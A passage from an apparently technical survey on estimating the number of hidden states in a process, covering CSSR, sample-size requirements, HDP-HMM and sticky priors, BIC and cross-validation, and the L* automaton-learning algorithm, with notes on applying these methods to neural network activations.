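Shalizi and colleagues instead have every ending in A lead to B on a 1. They find the correct two states and estimate that A produces a 0 with probability 0.497 and a 1 with probability 0.503. One rule that produces their state graph is to read transitions only from endings shorter than L, because these can gain a symbol without losing an old one. Under this rule, 0, 00 and 10 show that A leads to B, 01 shows that B leads to A, and 011 is given the same transition as the other endings in its state. P and Q lead to each other on a 1, and neither A nor B leads back to them, so the third step removes P and Q. The rule also explains why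 the algorithm needs L = 3 here, even though two symbols are enough to reveal either state. With L = 2, the only ending in B would not be shorter than L, so the rule could not use it to find where B leads.

The rule works because 0111 and 01 both end in an odd run of ones, but in general it assumes that the longest endings in a state have the same successors as the shorter ones, which the data have not shown. Henter and Kleijn (2013), in *Picking Up the Pieces*, also note that reproducing the published example requires a careful choice of scheme for identifying transitions. According to the manual for the original program, republished by the GitHub user stites in *CSSR*, the program has to "guess" the states of some strings it has not examined. A wrong guess can delete a transition that really occurs. It may then be impossible to determine the finished model's state from the data, or the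 model may give probability zero to a string that the data contain. Running the recovered machine over the original sequence takes little computation and can catch both errors.

### How many observations a split needs

In the Even Process, the test had to distinguish probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1. Smaller differences take far more data. To distinguish next-symbol probabilities p and q, one needs about this many observations of each history:

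n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here z₁ depends on the significance level and z₂ on the power, the chance of detecting a real difference. At the 5% level with 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84. For probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45, this gives

n = 2.80² × (0.2500 + 0.2475) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

At a significance level of 0.001, the default in the original program, the number of observations needed rises to about 3,400. Distinguishing 0.50 from 0.49 at the 5% level takes about 39,000. If one of the two samples is a state that already pools a very large number of observations, the new history needs only about half as many as the formula gives.

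The 1,560 observations are of a single history, so the whole sequence must be much longer. If all binary histories of a given length are equally common, observing each one 1,560 times takes about 50,000 symbols at length five and 1.6 million at length ten. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, histories of length three require 195 million.

The Simple Nonunifilar Source is an example of this limit on the count. Its causal states, one for each number of ones since the last 0, soon become hard to tell apart. After five ones the chance of a 0 is 0.417, and after six it is 0.429. Distinguishing these takes about 27,000 observations of each, and only 2.7% of positions follow exactly six ones, so the sequence needs about a million symbols. On a sample of that size, the companion draft reports that CSSR found L + 1 states with L from 1 to 5, so the setting determined the count. With L = 9 it found eight,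 fewer than the ten that histories of that length could distinguish. By the same formula, separating nine ones from ten would take about 70 million symbols.

### Choosing the two settings

If L is too small, some causal states have no ending short enough to identify them. The count may then be too low, but it can also be too high, because the second step may produce a wrong set of states that the fourth step splits into more states than the process has. If L is too large, the longest endings are too rare for reliable estimates. Chance differences then create false states, which the fourth step multiplies. With enough data, the count usually stays the same over a range of L between these extremes.

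The manual that stites republished suggests keeping L below log N / log k, for N symbols of data and an alphabet of size k. For 10,000 binary symbols this allows L = 13, at which length a typical string would occur about once. The suggestion comes from a theorem about whether estimates converge as the sample grows, so it gives an upper limit, not a recommended value. If the states' predictions are as close as 0.50 and 0.45, the sample-size calculation allows only histories of length two for the same 10,000 symbols. About ten observations of each history are enough if the predictions are as far apart as 0.5 and 1, and L can then be much larger. The right L therefore depends on how far apart the states' predictions are, which the analyst does not know in advance.

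The significance level sets the trade-off between missing real states and adding false ones. Suppose the data come from a fair coin, which has one causal state, and L is 10. Of the 2,046 endings to test, about 100 would fail by chance at a level of 0.05, and about two at 0.001. A strict level therefore makes sense with long histories, but finding a real state then takes more observations. The manual advises starting with a small L and a high significance level, then increasing L and lowering the level. If the state graph stays the same, one should record the version with the smallest L.

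### Guarantees and cost

Shalizi and colleagues argue that the probability of recovering the wrong states goes to zero as the sample grows, under three conditions. The probabilities of the futures that follow a given history must not change over time, the process must have finitely many causal states, and each state must have at least one history ending, no longer than L, that identifies it. The Simple Nonunifilar Source violates the second condition, and the Alternating Biased Coins violate the third, since no finite string reveals which coin comes next. The claim that CSSR assumes nothing about the number of states is therefore true only for processes that meet these conditions, and the analyst cannot confirm from the data alone that the source is one of them.

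They add that the significance level makes no difference in the limit, but their argument wrongly assumes that the test will never separate two samples whose frequencies differ by less than some fixed amount. The threshold of a test at a fixed significance level shrinks as the counts grow, so the test continues to separate some equal distributions however long the sample is. For the error to vanish, the significance level has to fall as the sample grows.

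The running time is modest for small alphabets. The program reads the data once, and after that its work depends on the number of endings, which is at most (kᴸ⁺¹ − 1)/(k − 1). This limit, which includes the empty ending, is 2,047 for a binary alphabet with L = 10 and 319 million for an alphabet of 50 symbols with L = 5, although a sample of N symbols can contain no more than N endings of any one length. In the worst case the time grows as k²ᴸ⁺¹, because the fourth step may split off one ending at a time and check all the others after each split.

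### Comparisons with other models

Variable-length Markov models also grow by examining longer histories, but each of their states consists of all the histories with one particular ending. In the Even Process, no single ending covers all the histories that lead to A, so such a model needs more and more states as L increases and never captures the process exactly. In their companion draft, Shalizi and colleagues tested an algorithm of this kind on a similar process, using the same statistical test as CSSR, and the number of states it produced grew exponentially with L. When every causal state does have a single ending, the two kinds of model are the same, so CSSR loses this advantage.

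Shalizi and Shalizi also compared CSSR with ordinary HMMs. They fitted HMMs with one to ten states and used cross-validation to select the one that gave the highest probability to new data. They then compared each model's probabilities for strings of ten symbols with the true ones, adding up the absolute differences over all such strings. This total runs from 0 to 2. The table gives averages over repeated trials.

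| True process | Symbols of data | Error, HMM | Error, CSSR | States, HMM | States, CSSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even Process (2 states) | 100 | 1.27 | 1.10 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| | 1,000 | 1.25 | 0.19 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| | 10,000 | 1.15 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Seven-state process | 100 | 1.41 | 0.70 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| | 1,000 | 1.40 | 0.21 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| | 10,000 | 1.40 | 0.06 | 2.3 | 7.2 |

With 10,000 symbols from the Even Process, both methods find two states, but the HMM's predictions are poor and CSSR's are nearly perfect. The form of the HMM may be part of the reason. The Even Process needs three states if the next state cannot depend on the symbol emitted, as in the textbook HMM, which has separate tables for transitions and emissions. But models with more states were available, and Shalizi and Shalizi report that these predicted new data worse as the training data increased, which suggests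 that the fitting procedure was getting stuck in poor solutions. They acknowledge that the HMMs would have done much better if the starting candidates had included the correct structure. The comparison is therefore good evidence that CSSR works on these two processes, but weak evidence against well-fitted HMMs.

### Noise and a limit on resolution

A little noise can turn a process with two causal states into one with infinitely many. Henter and Kleijn start with a source that emits 1 or 2 and switches symbol with probability 1/3 at each step, so the latest symbol determines its state. They then give each symbol a 0.2 probability of being replaced by one picked at random, which leaves 90% of the symbols correct.

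An observer of the noisy sequence can no longer rely on the latest symbol alone. Without noise, the next symbol is a 1 with probability 2/3 after either 1, 1 or 2, 1. With noise, the probability is 0.617 after 1, 1 and 0.590 after 2, 1, because an earlier 1 makes it more likely that the latest 1 is genuine. Symbols further back make smaller differences. Henter and Kleijn proved that the noisy source has infinitely many causal states, so more data will only lead CSSR to split further. Distinguishing the two histories above at the 5% level takes about 5,200 observations of each. In samples of more than 100,000 symbols, CSSR never recovered the original two-state structure and typically returned larger models.

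Their variant, robust causal states, changes only the test, replacing the number of observations n with n or a fixed maximum, whichever is smaller. Data beyond that maximum still improve the estimated probabilities but don't make the test more sensitive, so small enough differences never cause a split. With a maximum of 1,095, the variant recovered the two original states in all 200 trials at every sample size from a million symbols up. A sample of 10,000 symbols was nearly always enough when L was below 7.

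That maximum is another form of tolerance. Henter and Kleijn knew the source when they chose it, and their choice put the test's threshold near half the distance between the two true states. For unknown data, they suggest trying several values and looking for simple models. Their proof that the variant recovers the original states also requires that the noise add no new short strings. Substitutions in the Even Process violate this condition because they produce odd runs of ones. Noise is a common problem in practice, and Henter and Kleijn report that the state count typically rises rapidly with L on real data. A network's small prediction errors could have a similar effect when one runs the algorithm on its predictions.

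### Comparing whole machines

In *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes*, Christopher Strelioff and Crutchfield list possible state graphs and calculate how probable each is given the data, which avoids a long chain of separate tests. For binary sequences, their list contains more than 36,000 graphs with up to five states.

Unifilarity makes the calculation exact. For a given graph and starting state, the data determine the entire path, so one can simply count how often each state emits each symbol. Suppose a state can emit either symbol, and the path has it emit n₀ zeros and n₁ ones. Averaging over all possible values of its emission probability, with equal weight on each, contributes the factor

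n₀! n₁! / (n₀ + n₁ + 1)!

A state with only one possible symbol contributes a factor of 1, and a graph that forbids a symbol in the data gets probability zero for that starting state.

The string 0110111100 has four zeros and six ones, so its probability under a one-state coin is 4! 6!/11! = 1/2,310. In the Even Process's graph, the initial 0 rules out a start in B. Starting from A, A emits four zeros and three ones, and B emits the other three ones, which gives 4! 3!/8! = 1/280. Giving each starting state half the weight reduces this to 1/560. The string is therefore about four times as probable under the two-state graph as under the coin.

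The prior probabilities of the graphs also matter. If each additional state makes a graph 50 times less probable in advance, the coin remains the better explanation of these ten symbols. If the string occurs three times in a row, the data favor the Even Process's graph by about 207 to 1, which outweighs the penalty. The penalty for extra states therefore partly determines how many states are inferred, as the significance level does in methods that use tests. But this method also gives a probability for every graph on the list, so an analyst can see whether two states are nearly certain or only slightly more probable than three.

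The list is also an assumption. It limits the number of states, and allowing a sixth would bring it to more than a million graphs. It contains only graphs whose states differ in which futures are possible, not just in how probable those futures are. Henter and Kleijn's switching source is therefore missing even without noise, since both of its states allow every sequence. This restriction would be severe for a language model, which normally gives every token some probability at every step.

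### Reconstruction in current use

In *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts*, Kimpson and O'Leary (2026) used CSSR to test whether the waiting times between brief flashes of radio waves from three distant sources depend on earlier waiting times. They first checked that their software found the right number of states in 10,000 symbols from the Even Process. They then sorted each source's waiting times into bins with equal numbers of entries, treated the bins as symbols, and ran the algorithm with L = 5 and a significance level of 0.001.

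With four bins, the statistical complexity was 1.12 bits for the source with 1,613 waiting times and 0.99 bits for the one with 877. The third source, with 193 waiting times, gave a single state. As a null model, they shuffled each sequence 1,000 times and repeated the analysis. Only 0.5% of the shuffled sequences for the first source and 0.9% for the second reached the observed complexity. The shuffling was essential because there was too little data for the algorithm's own test to be reliable. With four bins and L = 5, the expected number of observations is less than one for each combination of a maximum-length history and a next symbol.

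These results are stronger evidence for memory than for any particular number of states. The algorithm returned three states for the first source and two for the second, but with three bins it returned a complexity of zero for both. Kimpson and O'Leary prefer to report complexity because they consider it more stable than the state count. They explain that false states emit nearly the same symbols as one another, but complexity depends on how often the process visits its states, not on what they emit. Indeed, many of their shuffled sequences had complexities around 0.7 to 0.8 bits. The comparison with shuffled data supports their conclusion whether or not complexity is more stable.

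Kimpson and O'Leary also found that the memory came from joining separate observing sessions. The main analysis had combined the sessions into one sequence per source, so some histories began in one session and ended in the next. This affected up to 12% of histories for the first source. When they counted only histories within a single session, the source's complexity at four bins fell from 1.12 bits to zero. The same error could arise with a training set of many short sequences, and the original CSSR program has an option to treat each line of a file as a separate series.

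The choice of bins also affected the results. With bins of equal width, most waiting times fell into one bin, and all three sources appeared to have no memory. When the bins had equal width on a logarithmic scale, only the first source appeared to have memory. CSSR finds the causal states of the symbols it receives, so the method used to convert continuous measurements into symbols can change the number of states it finds.

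## Letting a prior or a penalty choose the number of states

An HMM can model continuous measurements directly, without the bins that CSSR requires, but the usual fitting procedure needs the number of states in advance. Nonparametric Bayesian methods avoid this by allowing infinitely many states and adding a prior (a probability distribution over models before seeing any data) under which a finite sequence visits only a few of them. "Nonparametric" here means that the number of parameters has no fixed limit. Penalized methods instead fit models of several sizes and score each with a penalty that grows with its number of parameters.

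### An HMM with infinitely many states

Yee Whye Teh and colleagues published the standard nonparametric version, the hierarchical Dirichlet process HMM (HDP-HMM), in 2006. Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2011), in *A Sticky HDP-HMM with Application to Speaker Diarization*, describe its construction, which starts with a stick of length 1. Break off a random fraction v₁ of the stick, and the length of that piece is the weight β₁ of state 1. Break off a fraction v₂ of the remainder for state 2, and continue forever:

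v_k ~ Beta(1, γ)

β_k = v_k (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − v_{k−1})

The sign ~ means "is a random draw from", and Beta(1, γ) is a distribution over fractions with average 1/(1 + γ). When γ is 1, the average weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. When γ is 5, they begin 0.17, 0.14, 0.12, which gives many more states appreciable weight.

The weights β describe how popular each state is as a destination overall. Each state j then gets its own row of transition probabilities:

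π_j ~ DP(α, β)

DP stands for Dirichlet process, which here produces random rows whose average is β. A large α keeps every row close to β, while a small α lets each row concentrate on a few destinations. Each state k also gets emission parameters θ_k from a distribution H. The model then generates a sequence of states z and observations y:

z_t ~ π_{z_{t−1}}

y_t ~ F(θ_{z_t})

F is the emission family, such as the Gaussian distributions. The observation depends only on the current state, as in the textbook HMM, so the correct number of states for the Even Process is again three.

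The rows have to share their weights because otherwise they would not share any states. If every row broke its own stick and drew its own destinations from a continuous H, no two rows would have a destination in common, and the process could never return to a state it had left. Sharing β also tends to concentrate the rows on the same few states. Fox and colleagues tested this on data generated from a nine-state HMM with one central state and eight others that mostly lead back to it. They allowed up to 50 states and compared the shared prior with one that treats each row independently. The shared prior consistently gave fewer states and better predictions of new data. They note that independent rows can do as well when the states are clear from the data or the rows do not favor the same destinations.

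### How many states the prior expects

The concentration parameters γ and α determine how many states a sequence tends to visit before any data come in. This is easy to calculate if we generate the states in an equivalent way. Suppose the process has taken n steps from state j. On its next step from j, it repeats one of those n moves, picked at random, with probability n/(α + n). Otherwise it makes a fresh draw from the shared weights. If there have been m fresh draws across all the rows, then with probability γ/(γ + m) the next one produces a state that has never occurred. Otherwise it repeats an earlier draw.

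The expected number of fresh draws in n steps from one state is therefore

α/α + α/(α + 1) + … + α/(α + n − 1)

For α = γ = 1 and a sequence of 1,000 steps, we can start by guessing that the sequence visits four states equally often. Each state then accounts for 250 steps, and the sum gives 6.1 fresh draws per state, or about 24 in all. The same sum with γ in place of α and 24 terms gives 3.8 different states, close to the guess of four. Repeating the calculation for other values gives the following estimates, which would be lower if the process used some states more than others.

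| γ | α | Expected states in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 14 |
| 5 | 10 | 22 |

The number has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly. With α = γ = 1, a million steps raise it only from 3.8 to 4.7.

Most researchers infer γ and α along with everything else, but they still have to choose priors for them. In tests on artificial data, Fox and colleagues used a prior on γ with a mean of 100. In *Disentangled Sticky Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Hidden Markov Model*, Zhou, Gao and Paninski (2020) used one with a mean of 2, partly because a large γ generates too many states.

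### From samples to a number

No formula gives the posterior, the distribution over models after seeing the data. Researchers approximate it by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws one unknown at a time from its distribution given all the others. To redraw the state at step t, suppose the state before it is i and the state after it is l. The probability of choosing state k is then proportional to

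(αβ_k + n_{ik}) × (αβ_l + n_{kl}) / (α + n_k) × p(y_t | other observations in k)

Here n_{ik} is the number of moves from i to k elsewhere in the sequence, and n_k is the number of moves out of k. The formula needs a small correction when k equals i. State k is likely if the sequence often moves from i to k and from k to l, and if the observation resembles the others assigned to k. The same formula gives the probability of a new state, with the unbroken part of the stick as its weight.

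A sampler that updates the state at one time step at a time is slow when neighboring steps usually share a state. If it has split one true state into two, merging them requires many individually unlikely changes. Fox and colleagues therefore cap the number of states at some L well above the expected number and redraw the entire sequence of states at once. They do this with the standard forward–backward algorithm for HMMs, which takes time proportional to TL² for T observations.

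Beam sampling needs no cap on the number of states. In each round, it draws a threshold for every step, uniformly between zero and the probability of the current sequence's transition at that step. It then redraws the whole sequence using only the finitely many transitions whose probabilities exceed their thresholds. But improbable transitions are rarely available. Where the current transition has probability 0.9, an alternative with probability 0.001 becomes available about once in 900 rounds. A path that needs two of these in a row becomes available about once in 810,000 rounds.

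After each round, one can count the states that have at least one observation. The counts from many rounds, excluding the early ones, approximate the posterior distribution of the number of states. State labels are arbitrary and can change between rounds, which doesn't affect the count but makes it meaningless to average the parameters of "state 3" across rounds. Researchers often ignore very small states. In the nine-state test, Fox and colleagues applied another kind of tolerance by counting only states with more than 1% of the observations.

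The count can also depend on the sampler. In *A Linear-Time Particle Gibbs Sampler for Infinite Hidden Markov Models*, Tripuraneni, Gu and colleagues (2015) compared beam sampling with particle Gibbs, which proposes new state sequences by extending a small set of candidates step by step. On a recording of the current through a single ion channel, beam sampling gave five states and particle Gibbs gave four, although both runs appeared to have converged. On 1,000 characters from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, particle Gibbs settled at about ten states regardless of how many it started with, while the beam sampler's count was still falling and depended on the starting number. All these runs approximated the same kind of posterior, so the differences reflect incomplete sampling. Running several chains from both low and high starting numbers can detect the problem with little computation.

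### Redundant states and the sticky remedy

The plain HDP-HMM often returns too many states even when the sampler works well. Its prior treats staying in a state like any other move, since the average probability of going from j to k is β_k whether or not k equals j. Rapid switching between two nearly identical states can therefore explain a long stretch in one state almost as well as staying there, and once the sampler has found this pattern, the repeated moves reinforce it.

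The sticky HDP-HMM of Fox and colleagues adds a parameter κ that favors staying:

π_j ~ DP(α + κ, (αβ + κδ_j) / (α + κ))

Here δ_j is the distribution with all its probability on state j. The average probability of staying in j becomes (αβ_j + κ)/(α + κ). With α = 1, κ = 9 and β_j = 0.2, this is 0.92, compared with 0.2 in the plain model. The sampler infers κ from the data, and κ = 0 gives the plain model.

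One test used five states that each persisted with probability 0.98 and emitted one of 20 symbols. After 30,000 rounds of sampling, the plain model still gave substantial probability to sequences that switched rapidly between redundant states, and it predicted new data less well than the sticky model, which gave such sequences negligible probability. A second test checked whether the sticky model would miss fast switching that was real. On a four-state process that stayed in the same state only 40% of the time, it inferred a low persistence and recovered the states about as fast as the plain model, though with more variation between runs.

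Their main application was speaker diarization, working out who speaks when in a recording without knowing the number of speakers. They used 21 recorded meetings, typically with four to six speakers, and allowed up to 15 states. The table gives the diarization error rate, the standard measure of how much of the recording a system labels wrongly. In the last column, each state could emit from a mixture of many Gaussians instead of one.

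| Model | One Gaussian per state | Mixture of Gaussians per state |
|---|---|---|
| Plain HDP-HMM | 36.89% | 23.91% |
| Sticky HDP-HMM | 34.97% | 17.84% |

The best system in a 2007 competition on these recordings had an error of 18.37%. Stickiness lowered the error by six points with flexible emissions but by only two without them, and making the emissions flexible helped more than stickiness did. The plain model almost always gave the data a higher likelihood despite its larger errors, so likelihood would have been a misleading guide to the number of speakers. The prior for the persistence parameter κ/(α + κ) was also strong here, with a mean of 0.99.

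Zhou and colleagues point out that in the sticky model, the sum α + κ controls both how similar the rows are and how similar the states are in their persistence. The model therefore fits poorly when some speakers talk much longer than others but anyone may speak next. Their version separates the two properties and predicts better, but in their simulations it inferred about as many states as the other models. Stickiness may not apply to token sequences at all. The Zero-One-Random process, for example, never stays in the same state, so a sticky model that learned this would be close to the plain model and lose its protection against redundant states.

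Aguirre, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *Automatic Identification of Driving Maneuver Patterns using a Robust Hidden Semi-Markov Models* that a model still produces redundant states when it explicitly represents how long each state lasts. They added a step that merges states whose emission parameters differ by less than a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, this recovered the three true states in 80 of 100 simulations. On data from a car journey, a threshold of 0.5 reduced the number of states from 17 to 9, but nothing in those data indicates that 0.5 is the right value.

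### Whether the data determine the number

In a related class of models, Dirichlet process mixtures, more data do not reliably correct an excess of states. These models draw each observation independently from one of infinitely many components, with stick-breaking weights. In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor Process Mixtures for the Number of Components*, Miller and Harrison (2013) proved that when the data come from a finite mixture, the posterior for the number of components in use does not concentrate on the true number. The proof covers Dirichlet process mixtures and the more general Pitman–Yor mixtures, with nearly all discrete component families and many continuous ones, including multivariate Gaussians. *A Simple Example of Dirichlet Process Mixture Inconsistency*, also by Miller and Harrison (2013), shows that when the data come from a single standard normal distribution and the model's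 components are normal with the correct variance, the posterior probability of one cluster, the correct number, goes to zero as the sample grows.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. N observations from one distribution can be explained by a single cluster, or by that cluster with one observation split off on its own. The prior makes splitting off a particular observation γ/(N − 1) times as probable as keeping a single cluster. Any of the N observations could split off, so the total odds are γN/(N − 1), which approaches γ as N grows. The data multiply each split's odds by the ratio of that observation's probability density under a new cluster to its density under the existing cluster. This ratio averages 1 over observations from the true distribution, so the data do not reduce the total odds of these splits. By the same reasoning, splitting off two observations adds about γ/2 to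 the odds, splitting off three adds about γ/3, and so on, and the sum grows without limit. With γ = 1, small clusters of up to 31 observations are enough to bring the odds against a single cluster to 4 to 1 in a very large sample.

The extra clusters can be tiny, so the overall fit may still be good. Fox and colleagues cite a proof that, under mild conditions, the posterior of a Dirichlet process mixture converges to the true finite mixture. The mixture is then right even though the number of clusters is wrong. Ignoring clusters below a certain size may therefore give a sensible count, but the researcher has to choose that size.

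These theorems are about mixtures, which are the special case of HMMs where all the transition rows are the same. The HDP-HMM has a different prior and dependent observations. The calculation above also holds γ fixed, while Fox and colleagues infer it. The theorems are therefore a reason to distrust the number of states an HDP-HMM finds, but they do not prove that this number is inconsistent. The direct evidence against it comes from experiments in which Fox and colleagues and Aguirre and colleagues found redundant states. None of these papers proves that the sticky version finds the right number.

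### Extra states from the wrong emission family

Both the theorems and the calculation assume that the emission family is correct. If it is not, extra states can also appear because they improve the fit. In *An HDP-HMM for Systems with State Persistence*, Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2008) generated data from two states that each persisted with probability 0.98. Each state emitted from an equal mixture of two Gaussians, with means of 0 and 10 for one state and −7 and 7 for the other. When they fitted a model with a single Gaussian per state, the best explanation gave each of the four Gaussians its own state and switched rapidly among them. The sticky prior did not prevent this, because the model inferred a low persistence. Occasionally the sampler covered both Gaussians of a true state with one wide Gaussian, which brought the number of states closer to two without recovering that state's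 emission distribution.

When each state could have a mixture of Gaussians, the sticky model recovered the two states. The plain model did much worse, because nothing in it favored two states with two Gaussians each over four states with one each. With emissions this flexible, only persistence distinguishes a state from a Gaussian within a state, so an analyst who chooses the sticky model is in effect defining a state as something that lasts.

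More data can make this problem worse. If no finite mixture of Gaussians exactly matches the true emission distribution, a larger sample reveals smaller discrepancies, and each may justify another state, much as noise led CSSR to add states.

### Charging for parameters

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) offers a simpler approach. One fits a model of each size by maximum likelihood and picks the one with the lowest value of

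BIC = −2 log L + d log n

L is the highest likelihood the model achieves, d is its number of free parameters, n is the number of observations, and the logarithms are natural. A standard HMM with K states and M symbols that starts from its long-run distribution has K(K − 1) free transition probabilities and K(M − 1) free emission probabilities.

Henter and Kleijn's noisy two-state source is a good test. A one-state model can only treat the symbols as fair coin tosses, which gives a log-likelihood of −0.693 per symbol. The true two-state model improves this by about 0.023 per symbol. The following comparison uses these expected values in place of fitted ones.

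| Symbols | States | Free parameters | Log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | −69.3 | 143.2 |
| 100 | 2 | 4 | −67.0 | 152.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | −693.1 | 1,393.2 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 4 | −670.0 | 1,367.6 |

BIC would choose one state for 100 symbols and two for 1,000, switching at about 390. A third state could only fit noise, and it would add five parameters, so at 1,000 symbols BIC would choose it only if it raised the log-likelihood by more than 17. Unlike CSSR, BIC can recover the two states, because it compares HMMs and an HMM with two generator states describes the source exactly.

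However, the usual justification for BIC does not carry over to HMMs, because it assumes that the best-fitting parameters are unique. A model with a surplus state can describe the data equally well in many ways. The extra state may duplicate another, or the process may never visit it, in which case its emissions can be anything. *Overfitting hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states* (van Havre, Rousseau and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that the likelihood ratio is unbounded even when comparing one state with two. Other researchers have responded with heavier penalties that do have guarantees. BIC remains common as a rule of thumb, including for choosing the number of regimes in language models. Computing BIC also requires the highest likelihood for each number of states, so an analyst should start each fit from many random points.

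Instead of applying a penalty, cross-validation fits models of each size to part of the data and chooses the size that gives the rest the highest likelihood. The held-out part should consist of whole sequences or long blocks, because neighboring observations depend on one another. Because cross-validation measures prediction directly, it doesn't guard against a wrong emission family. If four single-Gaussian states predict better than two, it will choose four. Poor fits can also mislead it, and they probably explain the surplus states in Shalizi and Shalizi's HMMs for the Even Process.

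### Priors that empty surplus states

van Havre and colleagues deliberately fit too many states and use a prior that leaves the surplus ones without observations. Each row of the transition matrix gets a Dirichlet prior, whose weights act like imaginary transitions added to the observed ones. One destination gets a large weight and all the others get a small one. Because the favored destination is the same for every row, the process tends to return to it and the surplus states stay empty.

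In one test, they simulated 10,000 observations from two well-separated states and fitted a four-state model. The table gives the share of posterior samples in which exactly two states had any observations assigned to them.

| Large weight | Others equal to it | Others 0.01 | Others 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 172 | 0% | 97% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 88% | 100% |

With equal weights, every sample used all four states. The observations and the emission family were the same in both cases, so the prior alone determined whether the answer was two or four states, even with 10,000 observations.

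They also proved that, with suitable weights, the share of time spent in surplus states shrinks toward zero as the data grow. The theorem requires every transition between true states to be possible, which excludes the Even Process and the Zero-One-Random process. Its conditions are also impractical, because a ten-state model needs a large weight above 15,000, and in a simple example it took a million observations to overcome that weight and approach the true transition probabilities. They therefore recommend a large weight of 1 and small weights of 1/n, which the theorem does not cover. When a ten-state model was fitted to a process with three true states, these settings gave the right number of states in about a third of trials with 100 observations and in all trials with 500. When they moved the large weight to the diagonal, which, like the sticky prior, favors staying in the same state,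 only half of the trials with 500 observations gave the right number.

Van Havre and colleagues say they have not proved that the number of occupied states is a consistent estimate. Their simulations also assumed that each state's emission variance was known. When they inferred the variances as well, the model chose too few states, with large variances, unless the true states were extremely far apart. A wrong or loosely specified emission model can therefore make the count too high or too low.

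### What a nonparametric model still assumes

An HDP-HMM leaves the number of states open but fixes much else:

- The process has separate states, and the current one determines the probabilities of the next.
- Those probabilities never change. Słupiński and Lipiński (2024), in *The Recurrent Sticky Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Hidden Markov Model*, object that a car's chance of turning depends on where it is on the road, and they let persistence depend on the previous observation.
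- Once the state is known, the observations are independent of one another.
- The emissions belong to a chosen family, with a chosen prior for its parameters.
- The priors for γ, α and κ favor some numbers of states and some lengths of stay over others.

Reading a number from the fitted model adds a sampler, a stopping point and usually a minimum size for a state.

Because a transformer's layers bring in information from earlier positions, activation vectors at neighboring positions may have much in common that no small set of states can explain. An HDP-HMM can represent this dependence only by adding states, some of which may track the token's identity or its position in the sequence rather than the process the network has learned.

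The number of dimensions also causes difficulty. A Gaussian in 512 dimensions has 512 means and 131,328 variances and covariances. With 100,000 vectors, adding another such state would improve BIC only if it raised the log-likelihood by about 759,000, or 7.6 per vector. If the analyst assumes that the dimensions are uncorrelated within each state, the requirement falls to 0.06 per vector. The number of states can therefore depend heavily on a covariance assumption that has nothing to do with the process. Sampling also gets harder, because the parameters of a new state come from the prior and must explain some observations better than the existing states do. Fox and colleagues had this trouble on acoustic data with only 19 dimensions. Reducing the vectors to a few dimensions first would help, but the count would then depend on which dimensions the analyst kept.

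The emission model itself is questionable for a network. An HMM treats the spread of observations within a state as noise, but a trained network normally computes the same vector for the same input. Differences between vectors in one inferred state may therefore reflect real differences between beliefs. For example, the beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal, and a network that represents them linearly has a copy of it in its activations. A model with Gaussian emissions would cover this fractal with patches and count each patch as a state. More data could support smaller patches and a higher count, although the process has only three generator states.

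## Counting states from a network's predictions

An analyst can define states using only the network's next-token probabilities, which avoids having to choose an emission model for activation vectors. This approach treats the network as a black box, so the count requires no assumption about how the network stores information, but it also can't show how the network does so. A network that had memorized the right prediction for every short string of the Zero-One-Random process would give the same count as one that tracked the states A, B and C.

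### Histories that no continuation separates

The definition comes from automata theory, which studies machines that read a string and either accept or reject it. Two histories share a state if, for every continuation added to both, the machine accepts both resulting strings or rejects both. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, a finite automaton can reproduce the machine's decisions exactly when this rule groups the histories into finitely many classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state per class. Causal states apply the same idea to probabilities.

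A continuation that separates two states can be long and hard to find. Vafa and colleagues show two positions in their version of Connect-4 that allow the same next moves. The shortest continuation that separates them is four moves long, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves fail to separate them. A practical method therefore has to choose which continuations to try.

### The L* algorithm

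Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns a finite automaton using membership queries, which test whether the target machine accepts a given string, and equivalence queries, which test whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the answer includes a counterexample, a string that one of the two accepts and the other rejects.

The Even Process gives a small example. Suppose the machine accepts exactly those strings that the process can produce from state A, so that every 0 must follow an even number of ones. L* records the answers in a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation:

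| History | Accepted with nothing added | Accepted with 0 added |
|---|---|---|
| none | yes | yes |
| 1 | yes | no |
| 1, 0 | no | no |
| 0 | yes | yes |
| 1, 1 | yes | yes |
| 1, 0, 0 | no | no |
| 1, 0, 1 | no | no |

At first the table has only its first column. The machine accepts the empty string, 0 and 1, so all three histories look alike, and L* proposes a single state that accepts everything. The string 1, 0 is a counterexample. Its last symbol becomes the second column, which separates the history 1 from the empty history. L* then extends the history 1 by each symbol. The history 1, 0 has a new combination of answers, so it becomes a third state. Extending it produces no new combinations, and the next equivalence query succeeds. L* needed answers about only 11 strings.

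The result has three states, one more than the Even Process's two recurrent causal states, because strings that have already broken the rule need their own state. Published counts differ in whether they include this reject state. The Tomita grammars, seven simple binary languages that researchers often use as a test, need up to five states with it. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) reports at most four because its automata leave it out.

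As *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) explains, finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed list of examples is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. L* takes time polynomial in the number of states because it can ask questions instead of relying on a fixed list.

### Using a network to answer the queries

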